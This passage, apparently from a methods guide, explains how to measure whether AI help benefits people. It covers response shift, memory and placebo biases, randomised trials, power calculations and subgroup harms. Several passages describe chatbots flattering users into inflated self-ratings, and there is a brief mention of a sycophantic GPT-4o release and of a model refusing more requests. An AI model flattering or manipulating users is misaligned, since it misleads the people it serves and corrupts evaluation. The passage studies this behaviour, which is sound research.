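The original scores show an improvement of 9.3 points, but the then-test shows nearly 27. McPhail and Haines attributed most of the gap to poor memory. When they corrected each patient's perceived improvement for the error in recalling the old score, the average fell to 11.0, close to the original 9.3.

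That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the correction almost guarantees it. In terms of the averages, the corrected improvement is

$$(72.5 - 45.7) + (47.5 - 63.2) = (72.5 - 63.2) + (47.5 - 45.7).$$

The first bracket on the right is the original improvement. The second is close to zero because patients gave nearly the same answer to the last two questions, which they answered one after the other. Someone who couldn't remember the old score may have repeated the number they had just given. The study shows that two reasonable methods can give results that differ almost threefold, but it doesn't show which result is nearer the truth.

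Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy, and again for a then-test, in which they looked back after treatment and rated how they had been before it. If the then-test worked as intended, patients' reasoning should have differed less between the two sets of answers they gave on the same day than between their answers before and after treatment. It differed slightly more, in 57 per cent of comparisons against 54 per cent. Patients referred to the same period as they had originally, and described their condition in the same way, in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One man, asked about the week before his treatment, described his life before he had cancer. The researchers concluded that the then-test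 may replace "one set of biases with another".

Statistical methods can look for response shift without relying on memory, by checking whether answers to different questions still relate to each other as they did before. If people's pain scores improve much more than their other answers would predict, they may be judging pain by a different standard. In Sawatzky and colleagues' review, the most common method of this type detected recalibration in 16 per cent of tests, compared with 39 per cent for the then-test. Memory errors may explain part of that gap, although the two methods were mostly used in different studies. If every answer shifts together, the statistical method can't distinguish the shift from a real improvement.

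### Memory and the present

When surveys ask people directly whether they have got better, present state bias can distort the answers. Terluin and colleagues represented it in their simulations with a weight $q$, which is 0 for someone who remembers their starting point perfectly and 1 for someone who has forgotten it and goes only by how they feel now:

$$\text{perceived change} = q\,(\text{now} - \text{group's average start}) + (1-q)\,(\text{now} - \text{own start}).$$

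The group's average starting score stands in for the scores people have forgotten, on the assumption that they guess too high about as often as too low. Suppose the average start was 40 on a scale where higher is better, and someone falls from 70 to 65. If $q$, the weight on the average start, is 0.4, her perceived change is 0.4 × (65 − 40) + 0.6 × (65 − 70) = 7. She reports an improvement even though she got worse, because her current score is well above the group's average start.

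The evidence conflicts on how common this is. According to *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, several studies found that patients' present health influenced their answers more than their earlier health did, yet the answers tracked measured changes closely. In *Agreement between pre-post measures of change and transition ratings*, the two influences were about equal, as they should be. But patients' scores before and after treatment together explained at most about 15 per cent of the variation in how much they said they had changed, so their answers mainly reflected something other than the change the questionnaires had measured.

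People's beliefs about the help may partly explain why they misreport its effect. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people infer their past state from their present one and their beliefs about how they should have changed. Someone who assumes a course worked may conclude that she was worse before it. People can also be wrong about whether an AI made them faster or slower, as software developers were in one trial.

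The depression trials in *Responsiveness of PROMIS and Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) Depression Scales* avoided relying on memory by asking patients to rate their current mood at the start and at the end. Response shift can still affect such ratings, including Bill's scores of 8 and 5, which came from the same kind of question.

### Expectation

People who expect help to work may report that it did, even when nothing else has changed. *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes a trial of 46 asthma patients that compared a real inhaler with a dummy inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment. The trial measured both how forcefully patients could breathe out and how much relief they felt.

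| Treatment | Improvement in breathing test | Relief patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| Real inhaler | 20.1% | 50% |
| Dummy inhaler | about 7.5% | 45% |
| Sham acupuncture | about 7.5% | 46% |
| Nothing | about 7.5% | 21% |

Patients reported nearly as much improvement with the dummy inhaler as with the real one, but on the breathing test the dummy was no better than no treatment. Feeling less breathless has some value in itself, but it could be dangerous if it led someone whose airways were still narrow to delay using a drug they needed.

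A label saying that a product uses AI can raise expectations in a similar way. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles, and some believed that an AI was adapting the task to help them. There was no AI, but those who believed in it expected to do better and were just as optimistic after finishing.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tried the same trick with an ordinary office mouse. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets in three rounds, using the same mouse with the same settings each time. In one round, the researchers said that an AI was smoothing and speeding up the cursor. In another, they said that an AI was adjusting it to the student's heart rate and sweat, which a fake sensor pretended to measure. They even staged a connection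 error to make the story convincing.

Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other rounds, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each AI version. The label didn't significantly change how hard they found the task or how usable they found the mouse, and they were no faster or more accurate. Yet in interviews, most said they had noticed the AI helping, some called the mouse "smoother" or "faster", and nobody suspected a trick. A study of 28 people could miss a small effect, and people may judge a mouse unusually accurately because they can see at once where the cursor goes. Someone who gets advice about a marriage has much less evidence to correct their expectations.

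Medical researchers have tried to measure how much expectation inflates results by comparing blinded trials, in which patients don't know which treatment they are getting, with trials in which they do. The highest estimate comes from a review cited in *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*. In that review, patients who knew their treatment exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations, about twice the typical recalibration, and by more for procedures such as acupuncture. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined 47 studies of the question and found a modest effect that they regard as uncertain.

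Trials of prostate cancer treatments don't fit the pattern. *Investigating the impact of open label design on patient‐reported outcome results* covered 98 of them and found that blinding made no significant difference to how well patients' reports matched the clinical results. Where the new treatment worked better clinically, patients also reported doing better on it in 16 of 19 blinded trials but only 15 of 36 unblinded ones, the reverse of what inflated reports would produce. This may be because the unblinded trials tested harsher treatments. Even so, an evaluator can't correct for patients' expectations by subtracting the same amount from every result.

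### Recovery that would have happened anyway

People tend to look for help when things are at their worst, and many bad spells pass. Someone who writes to an AI on the night of a terrible row with her sister will probably feel better a week later, whatever it replies. If she then reports that the AI helped, she may be crediting it with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

Part of this is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose that stress scores average 50, and that 64 per cent of the variation on any one day reflects lasting differences between people, while the rest reflects passing ups and downs. For people who ask for help when they score 70, the expected score some weeks later is

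$$50 + 0.64 \times (70 - 50) = 62.8.$$

They would improve by about 7 points without any help.

*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) estimated how much patients improve without treatment, using 37 trials that randomly assigned them to a treatment, a placebo or nothing. Patients who got nothing improved by 0.24 standard deviations, those on a placebo by 0.44 and those on the treatment by 1.01. So about a quarter of the improvement among treated patients would have happened anyway, and another fifth came from the placebo effect. For nausea, 45 per cent of the improvement would have happened without treatment, but untreated insomnia didn't improve at all.

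Krogsbøll and colleagues left out four trials on high blood pressure. In three of them, doctors had monitored patients for four to eight weeks before treatment began, by which time any unusually high readings had come down. Researchers evaluating an AI could likewise measure people several times before the help starts. But few people in a crisis would agree to wait that long, and some problems improve steadily instead of fluctuating, so a control group is usually better.

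### Politeness, top marks and missing answers

People may also be kind and say that something helped when it didn't. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, found in 450 interviews in Bangalore that people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. It therefore helps if the person asking has no obvious stake in the answer, or if nobody asks in person. In an experiment by Chang and Krosnick (2010), people who answered on a computer were less inclined to give socially desirable answers than people who spoke to an interviewer over an intercom.

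Ratings can also hide differences between versions of an assistant when nearly everyone gives top marks. If 95 per cent of users already give it five stars, even a far better version can raise that figure by only 5 points. According to Stanford's business school, consumers tend to give five stars by default, and a slider might draw their attention to the other options. But some people in the study it describes swiped the slider straight to the end. *Patient reports of the outcomes of treatment* describes how medical researchers had the same problem with satisfaction scores, so they asked patients how much their health had changed instead. Answers to that question vary more, but they are again subject to errors of memory.

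Some people never answer a survey, and those who do may not be typical. Of the invented tenants described earlier, 70 in 100 recover their deposits with the AI and 60 in 100 without it. If 80 per cent of those who got their money reply, but only 40 per cent of those who didn't, the recovery rate among the replies is 82 per cent with the AI and 75 per cent without it. Both figures are too high, and the AI's apparent benefit shrinks from 10 points to about 7. Successful tenants who never had the AI may also see little reason to fill in a survey about it. If only 60 per cent of them reply, the measured recovery rate for tenants without the AI falls to 69 per cent, and the AI's apparent benefit rises to 13 points.

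*Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review that found that when patients know which group they are in, those in the control group drop out more often than those receiving the treatment. Researchers can reduce the problem by sending reminders, paying everyone the same amount to reply, and using records to find out what happened to people who don't reply.

### What a random comparison removes

Suppose researchers decide at random who gets the AI, so that the two groups are alike on average at the start. The difference in how much the groups say they improved is then

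$$\text{benefit} + (\text{error in AI group} - \text{error in control group}).$$

Errors of the same size in both groups cancel out, however large they are.

| Source of error | Does it cancel? |
|---|---|
| Natural recovery | Yes, because both groups would have recovered equally without the AI |
| Faulty memory | Only if people's beliefs about the help don't change how they remember the start |
| Expectation | Only if both groups expect equally good results |
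| Politeness | Only if both groups feel equally obliged to the researchers |
| Top marks | No, because people near the top of the scale can't show any further benefit |
| Missing answers | Only if the people who reply still represent their groups |
| Changed standards | Only if they would have changed in the same way without the AI |

Expectations are hard to equalise when one group gets nothing. *The nocebo effect as a source of bias* points out that patients on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, so they may report worse symptoms or slower recovery. It also describes a trial of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Patients reported muscle symptoms equally often on the statin and the placebo while nobody knew who was taking which, but those on the statin reported more once they knew. Comparing two unlabelled assistants largely avoids this problem, but it can't show whether either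 is better than no assistant.

Randomisation does not prevent misreporting when the AI itself changes people's standards. Suppose people in a trial rate how well they are coping from 0 to 10. Both groups start at 4 and, by the standards they held at the start, both reach 5 after six weeks. But a chatbot has spent those weeks telling its users how well they are coping, so they now rate the same state a 7. The trial would wrongly show a 2-point benefit from the chatbot, and recruiting more people would only make that estimate look more certain. The error can also go the other way. An assistant that helps someone see that he drinks too much might improve his life but lower his rating of how he is coping, much as Howard's trainees rated themselves as more dogmatic.

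*FITNET's Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Is Ineffective*, a fiercely critical review of an online treatment for adolescents with chronic fatigue syndrome, raises this concern about any therapy that aims to change how people perceive their symptoms. It adds that people who have worked hard at a treatment may need to feel that it was worthwhile. Neither point proves that such a therapy failed. If someone's main problem is worry, a calmer view of their situation may be the benefit they came for. But if they came because they couldn't get out of bed, it would be better to find out whether they now can.

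### Checking what people say against other evidence

Records and tests are the most direct checks, because a chatbot's flattery can't change a bank balance or the result of a breathing test. A trial of a job-search AI could look at payslips, and a trial of a sleep AI could use a wrist-worn device. But these measures can't show whether someone is lonely or in pain. *Navigating blinding challenges in complex intervention trials* accepts that patients' own reports are sometimes the only meaningful measure, and recommends pairing them with measures that don't depend on what patients believe about their treatment. Researchers can be more confident when the two agree, and should be cautious about both when they conflict.

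Friends, relatives and teachers can describe changes that the person has missed or explained away, but they have expectations too. Pitre and colleagues found three studies of trials in which some assessors knew who had received the treatment and others didn't. Odds ratios from the assessors who knew favoured the treatment about 14 per cent more. A sister who is asked whether someone has been easier to live with should therefore not know whether he has been talking to an AI, which may be difficult to arrange if they live together.

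Anchoring vignettes, which are fixed descriptions of example cases, directly test whether people's rating standards have changed. Everyone rates the same short description at the start and at the end. It might describe a woman who sleeps five hours a night and has stopped answering her friends' messages. Because the description stays the same, a different rating suggests that the person's standard has changed. If someone's rating of her own coping rises from 4 to 7, while her rating of the woman in the description rises from 4 to 6, then 2 of her 3 points of improvement may come from a more generous standard.

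This calculation works only if people judge themselves and the woman in the vignette by the same standard, and a flattering AI could easily change that. If a chatbot persuades a user that most people sleep badly, both of her ratings would change, and researchers could detect the shift from her rating of the woman. But telling her that she in particular is remarkably resilient might raise only her rating of herself. Her improvement would then look real even after researchers adjusted for the vignette, and they would need a sleep record or her sister's account to discover that she was still awake at four in the morning.

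## Comparing with what would have happened without the AI

A sleep record can show that someone sleeps better than she did six weeks ago, but not that a chatbot is the reason. To find out whether it is, researchers have to estimate how she would have slept without it. The most reliable way is to decide at random who gets the chatbot and then compare the two groups, because easier comparisons can be badly wrong.

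### Before and after, users and non-users

In Camden, New Jersey, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers visited some of the city's most frequent hospital patients after they went home. A comparison of patients before and after they joined suggested that the programme had cut admissions by 38 percentage points. But patients joined during a repeat hospital stay, so regression to the mean would have reduced their admissions anyway. Researchers then randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to ordinary care. In the programme group, 62.3 per cent had been readmitted within 180 days, against 61.7 per cent of those who got ordinary care.

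Comparing users with non-users can mislead for a different reason. People choose whether to use something, so the two groups may already differ. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, describes a study of a workplace wellness programme in which researchers chose at random which employees to invite. Among everyone invited, 10.8 per cent left their jobs, compared with 12 per cent of everyone not invited, and the researchers concluded that the programme hadn't kept people in their jobs. Comparing employees by whether they took part would have suggested that it had, because 7.2 per cent of those who took part left, compared with 15.4 per cent of those who didn't.

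In the notation of potential outcomes, where $E$ means an average, a comparison of users with non-users adds together two things:

$$E[Y \mid \text{used}] - E[Y \mid \text{did not}] = \underbrace{E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid \text{used}]}_{\text{benefit to users}} + \underbrace{E[Y(0) \mid \text{used}] - E[Y(0) \mid \text{did not}]}_{\text{difference without any AI}}$$

Suppose 75 per cent of tenants who choose to use an AI recover their deposits, compared with 50 per cent of those who don't. If the users are better organised, and 65 per cent of them would have recovered their deposits without the AI, then the AI accounts for only 10 points of the 25-point gap.

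Random assignment makes the last term zero on average, because a coin toss has nothing to do with how organised a tenant is. The average benefit is then simply the difference between the two groups' average outcomes:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)] \approx \bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Chance may still put more of the organised tenants in one group, but this matters less in larger groups, and the margin of error allows for it. Randomisation also balances differences that nobody measured. The researchers who compared satisfied and dissatisfied patients could adjust only for the illnesses they knew about, and had to argue about the rest.

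### What the control group gets

The size of the benefit depends on what the control group gets instead of the AI. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that 70 in 100 tenants with the AI recover their deposits, whatever the control group gets.

| Control group gets | Deposits recovered per 100 | Benefit of the AI | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 10 | Is the AI better than whatever tenants would do by themselves? |
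| A neutral chat | 60 | 10 | Does the advice help, or just having something to talk to? |
| A web search | 64 | 6 | Does the AI add to what tenants could look up? |
| A human adviser | 68 | 2 | Could the AI replace an advice line? |
| Another AI model | 69 | 1 | Which model should tenants use? |

A neutral chat is most useful as a control when conversation itself might help, so a British trial of personal advice had its control group talk to an AI about hobbies. A web search is the usual control when the worry is that AI gives people abilities they would otherwise lack. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a trial that gave 153 novices either AI or only the internet for eight weeks of laboratory work in biology. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares AI with human experts. In that study, 43 people each carried out a research idea from one or the other, and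 neither they nor the reviewers who judged the results knew which.

Researchers can also compare an elaborate AI with a plain one. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), some students discussed their essays with a chatbot built to question their reasoning, and others with a general tutoring chatbot. Both chatbots had instructions not to write the essay. The researchers didn't tell students that the study compared two approaches, which helps keep expectations equal.

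The help the AI group received needs an equally exact description. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which undergraduates reviewed construction engineering with lecture slides alone or with an AI assistant. Students given the assistant and a framework for writing prompts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides group on a test without AI. Those given the assistant without the framework scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides group.

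It is hard to keep a control group away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that participants may use commercial AI tools "after hours", whereas people in a drug trial can't easily get an unapproved drug. If 30 per cent of the control group secretly use an equally good AI, the trial will measure a true benefit of 10 points as 7, and will need about twice as many people to detect it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such trials. Their suggestions included lending participants restricted laptops and offering an amnesty at the end to those who admit breaking the rules.

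Researchers can at least check whether participants' use of other AI affects a study's results. *Tailored to you* (2026), which compared chatbots personalised in different ways, asked participants how often they used other AI and repeated its analyses with the answers included. This did not change which differences between chatbots were significant at the 5 per cent level.

### Person, task or clinician

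Assigning each person to one group for the whole trial suits help with lasting effects, such as tutoring or support with loneliness. For short, separate jobs, researchers can instead randomise tasks, so that the same person does some with the AI and some without. Differences in skill between people then matter much less, so the trial can be very small. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) detected a benefit from an AI agent with only five people, who tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, but it couldn't determine whether the agent helped in some fields and not others. This design also fails if people learn something from the AI and then use it in the tasks they do without the AI.

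When a doctor uses the AI and the patient is the recipient, the same problem arises between patients. A doctor who learns from the AI about one patient's rash may treat the next patient better too, even if that patient is in the control group. Randomising doctors or whole clinics rather than individual patients, which statisticians call a cluster design, avoids this.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomised both doctors and patients at a Chinese hospital. They put 117 doctors in an exposed group and 62 in an unexposed group. When patients booked online with an exposed doctor, a random half received a link to a medical chatbot to use before the visit. Both halves saw the same doctors, so comparing them gives the effect of offering the chatbot. Comparing patients without a link across the two groups of doctors shows whether exposed doctors changed how they treated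 patients who weren't offered the chatbot. They didn't, but patients had used the chatbot before only about 9 per cent of visits to exposed doctors, so the result might be different in a clinic where most patients arrive with AI advice.

### When to measure

Chen and colleagues found that patients offered the chatbot got fewer prescriptions and more diagnostic tests. In the months after the experiment, the difference in prescriptions faded but some of the extra testing continued. A single measurement on the day of the visit would not have shown these changes. Researchers should choose a measurement date based on when the outcome they care about could have happened, and use the same date for both groups.

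AI changes quickly, which is a problem for long trials. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. The model being tested may also change. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun refusing more requests. If a model changes for everyone at once, the trial still gives a fair estimate, but of a changing product. Researchers who want to test one version need the developer to keep it available unchanged.

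### Counting everyone

Patients in the Chinese trial used the chatbot before only 17.1 per cent of the visits for which they had a link. Those who used it were more likely to be young, male and employed, so comparing them with the control group would mix the chatbot's effect with the effects of those differences. The main analysis therefore compared everyone offered the chatbot with everyone not offered it, which researchers call intention-to-treat analysis. The offer lowered the chance of getting a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent.

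If the offer changed nothing for people who ignored it, the whole 4.6 points must come from the 17.1 per cent of visits where patients used the chatbot. The effect on those visits is then

$$\frac{4.6}{0.171} \approx 27 \text{ percentage points}.$$

A hospital deciding whether to send patients links to the chatbot should look at the smaller number, because most patients will ignore the links. A patient who intends to use the chatbot may care more about the larger number, though it describes only the kind of people who accepted the offer.

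Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the Camden data and found that patients who participated more had fewer readmissions 30 and 90 days after discharge. The team, which included researchers from the organisation behind the programme, argued that analysis by assigned group can miss such effects. That is true, but engagement with the nurses was not randomly assigned. Patients who are well enough to keep appointments may be more likely to stay out of hospital anyway, so the finding doesn't show that the programme worked, though it is a reason to run another trial.

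People who drop out cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a trial starts with 100 tenants in each group and loses 10 from each. Among those who remain, 63 of 90 with the AI recover their deposits and 54 of 90 without it, or 70 per cent against 60. If every missing tenant in the AI group failed and every missing tenant in the control group succeeded, the true totals would be 63 and 64, and the AI would show no benefit. That extreme is unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing tenants. In Chen and colleagues' trial, about 11 per cent of visits in the chatbot group led to a completed patient survey, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group, so they treat the survey's finding of lower satisfaction with caution. The prescription figures don't have this weakness because they came from hospital records.

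Researchers also need to choose their main outcome before they see the results. If they test a useless AI on 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent level, they have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" result. Registering the plan publicly lets readers check whether the headline outcome was the intended one. The team running the biology trial registered its protocol before participants began. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which presents the trial's results, reports that the team registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before learning who had been in which group.

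### How many people a trial needs

Trials usually aim for 80 per cent power at 5 per cent significance, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of a chosen size and a 5 per cent chance of finding an effect when there is none.

With $n$ people in each group, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. A result counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in all. Solving for $n$, with $d$ as the effect in standard deviations, gives

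$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}.$$

A trial needs about 63 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, and about 1,570 per group to detect an effect of 0.1. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants. Two equal groups of 55 can detect an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect to expect from a few conversations.

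For an event that either happens or doesn't, the formula uses the two rates:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

To detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent in the rate of an event such as a serious medical error, a trial needs about 10,800 people per group. The number also depends heavily on what the control group gets. By the same formula, a trial of the tenants' AI needs about 350 people per group if the control group gets nothing, 8,400 if it gets a human adviser and 33,000 if it gets the slightly worse model.

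Randomising clinicians raises the number again, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes and so each one adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation, or ICC, measures this similarity. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the multiplier for clusters of $m$ people:

$$1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

With 90 patients per clinician and an ICC of only 0.01, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + 89 × 0.01, or about 1.9. The trial that needed 1,570 people per group would then need nearly 3,000 per group, spread across 33 clinicians. Adding patients to each clinician soon stops helping. With an ICC of 0.01, 15 clinicians per group would be too few no matter how many patients each one saw.

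Low take-up increases the required sample even more. If only 17 per cent of people use what they are offered, the effect of the offer is about a sixth of the effect of use, and detecting it takes about 34 times as many people as if everyone used it. Measuring people at the start reduces the number needed. If starting scores correlate at 0.6 with final scores, adjusting for them cuts the required number by 36 per cent, from 1,570 to about 1,000. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, gained precision similarly by using language models to turn text about participants into numbers to adjust for.

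All these figures depend on a chosen effect size. Hislop, Adewuyi and colleagues (2014), in *Methods for Specifying the Target Difference in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, point out that too small a target wastes resources and may be unethical, while too large a target makes a trial miss effects patients would care about. The most common method in the 777 studies they reviewed was to use an anchor, as researchers do to find a minimal important change.

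### When a trial finds no significant difference

A result that isn't significant means only that the trial can't rule out zero effect. It may not rule out a large benefit either. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, shows what the trial has ruled out. The invented trials below all compare giving tenants the AI with giving them nothing.

| Tenants per group | Recovered with AI | Recovered without | Difference in points, with 95% confidence interval |
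|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66% | 60% | +6 (−13 to +25) |
| 3,000 | 61% | 60% | +1 (−1.5 to +3.5) |
| 20,000 | 61% | 60% | +1 (+0.04 to +1.96) |

Neither of the first two results is significant. We can learn almost nothing from the first, which came from the smallest trial, but the second shows that the AI makes little difference. The third result is significant, although the benefit is no larger.

An equivalence test makes this reasoning formal. Before the trial, researchers choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 5 points either way. They conclude that the two options are equivalent only if they can reject both a benefit and a harm larger than 5 points, each at the 5 per cent level. This means the whole 90 per cent confidence interval has to lie between −5 and +5. The second trial passes, with an interval from −1.1 to +3.1, and the first fails badly. If the AI truly made no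 difference, a trial would need about 1,650 tenants per group for an 80 per cent chance of passing. A company that wants to replace human advisers with a cheaper AI could use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the AI is worse by more than 5 points.

In the Camden trial, the readmission rate was 0.8 points higher with the programme, with an interval from −6.0 to +7.6. That is compatible with a cut of 5 points, which some hospitals would pay for, but not with one close to 38. The biology trial also found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed the three core tasks, although there were signs that it helped with individual steps. METR interprets this as evidence that the risk was lower than most experts had thought, but warns that a trial may underestimate what people could do once they have learned to use AI well.

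### People the average hides

An AI can help people on average and still harm some of them. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even a perfect experiment of unlimited size generally can't reveal the exact share of people a change made worse off, only upper and lower limits on it. Among the tenants, 60 in 100 recover their deposits without the AI and 30 in 100 fail to with it. Anyone the AI harmed would have recovered their deposit without it but failed to with it, so the share harmed is between 0 and 30 in 100.

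Knowing more about people narrows the range. Suppose half the tenants rent from companies and half from private landlords who know them and may take offence at a stiff letter.

| | Recovered without AI | Recovered with AI | Possible number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tenants of companies | 15 | 30 | 0 to 15 |
| 50 tenants of private landlords | 45 | 40 | 5 to 10 |
| All 100 | 60 | 70 | 5 to 25 |

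The trial now shows that at least 5 tenants lost their deposits because of the AI, which the overall gain of 10 had hidden. Giving the letter only to tenants whose landlords are companies would raise recoveries from 70 to 75.

Trials of AI at work suggest that its effects are often uneven. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), access to an AI assistant helped middling customer service staff at Alibaba identify problems 10.9 per cent faster, but helped top performers do so only 3.9 per cent faster. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a customer service experiment in which highly skilled workers' conversations sometimes got slightly worse, and a telemarketing trial in which AI made less skilled sales staff slower. The AI in the telemarketing trial had screened out uninterested customers and left the staff with harder cases, so their speed alone is a poor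 measure of whether it helped them.

A difference in effect between subgroups is much harder to detect than an average effect. If a trial splits its participants into two equal subgroups, each subgroup's effect is estimated from half the people, which doubles the variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming the subgroups in advance, because a search through dozens of them will turn up some that appear to have been harmed just by chance.

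It also matters whether researchers define the groups by something that was true before the AI was introduced. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) randomised 318 university students and found that those who engaged little with the AI gained nothing, and in some cases did worse than the control group. The AI may have harmed them, or they may be students who engage little with any kind of teaching.

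### When nobody will go without AI

Some software developers have already declined to join trials that might make them work without AI, and more people may do the same as they come to rely on it. The simplest alternative is to compare two versions of an assistant, which suits an AI developer choosing between them. But even if version A serves people better than version B, both may still leave them worse off than no assistant would.

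A second option is to leave everyone free to use AI and randomly choose who gets encouragement, such as a reminder or a free subscription. Suppose that encouragement raises the share of tenants using an AI from 50 to 70 per cent, and that 2 more tenants in every 100 recover their deposits. If the encouragement affects deposits only by increasing AI use, the benefit to the tenants it persuaded is 2 ÷ 0.20, or 10 more deposits recovered per 100 tenants. Such a trial needs about 25 times as many people as one where everyone follows their assignment to use AI or not, and it doesn't measure the benefit to people who would have used AI without encouragement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) did something similar by sending AI-written criticism to researchers whose manuscripts were chosen at random. Those who received it revised more and later used AI more. Many may never have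 opened it, so the average probably understates the effect on those who did.

An organisation that plans to give the AI to all its clinics can introduce it in stages and choose the order by lottery. The clinics still waiting serve as the control group. The *Hotspotters Project*, a Dutch trial of coordinated care for people with problems in several areas of life, has planned waits of two to eight months. Its researchers expect the longer waits to show how much people's use of care falls before any help starts. The analysis must separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changes over the same months, and it can't measure effects that appear only after the last clinic has joined.

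In a micro-randomised trial, the same person gets help chosen at random on each occasion. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) reports on 25 trainee therapists who practised on simulated patients for five weeks. After each session, the system picked one of four review activities at random, typically seven times per student. One activity showed students AI feedback on particular things they had said and asked them to write a better reply. Students rated it 1.29 points higher on a 7-point scale than the most basic activity. But in their next session after it, they used strong questions less, which was one of the four skills the software scored.

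Approval and outcome diverged here too, but the evidence is weak. The drop in questions was only just significant, and students rated 91 of their 171 sessions, so the ratings may not be typical. The students might also have been trying out techniques that the software didn't score. A micro-randomised trial is good at finding effects that show up by the next session. If an activity slowly makes someone a better therapist, the gain will carry over into sessions that follow other activities, and the comparison won't detect it.

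### Ethical limits

Withholding help at random is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the help works, and when the control group keeps everything it would otherwise have had. A trial of an AI for depression shouldn't ask people to give up their therapist. If someone in the control group becomes suicidal, the researchers have to get them help, even though this makes the groups harder to compare.

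Testing harmful behaviour needs more care, because the researchers expect some participants to be worse off. Ibrahim and colleagues gave people a flattering AI for three weeks to study its effects. Adults can agree to a modest risk like this, but telling them exactly what to look for would spoil the result. Researchers can describe the general risks beforehand, explain the rest afterwards and stop early if people are suffering. Some experiments would still be wrong, such as giving sick people false medical advice to see who follows it. Researchers can instead ask healthy volunteers what they would do in an imagined case, as Cheng and colleagues did with imagined disputes.

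A trial can also endanger people outside it. The biology trial taught novices skills related to reconstructing a virus. An ethics board approved the trial, and a separate group of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication before authorising it.

Avoiding such trials doesn't always protect people. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o to the public without testing it for sycophancy, whereas a trial like that of Ibrahim and colleagues exposes several hundred people who have agreed to take part.

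## Trials of AI help with health and personal problems

Since 2025, researchers have published trials of AI help for patients at clinics in Nairobi, people with career or relationship worries, distressed students and people getting over a breakup. Many of these trials recorded both what people thought of the help and what happened to the people it was meant to help. Opinions and outcomes often didn't match, and the size of the mismatch depended a good deal on what the control group received.

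### The first Kenyan study

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with about three years of medical training. In early 2025 it gave half of these clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means the tool found no problem, a yellow mark offers advice the clinician can open or ignore, and a red alert pops up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision and the patient never sees the AI, so the clinician is the user and the patient is the recipient.

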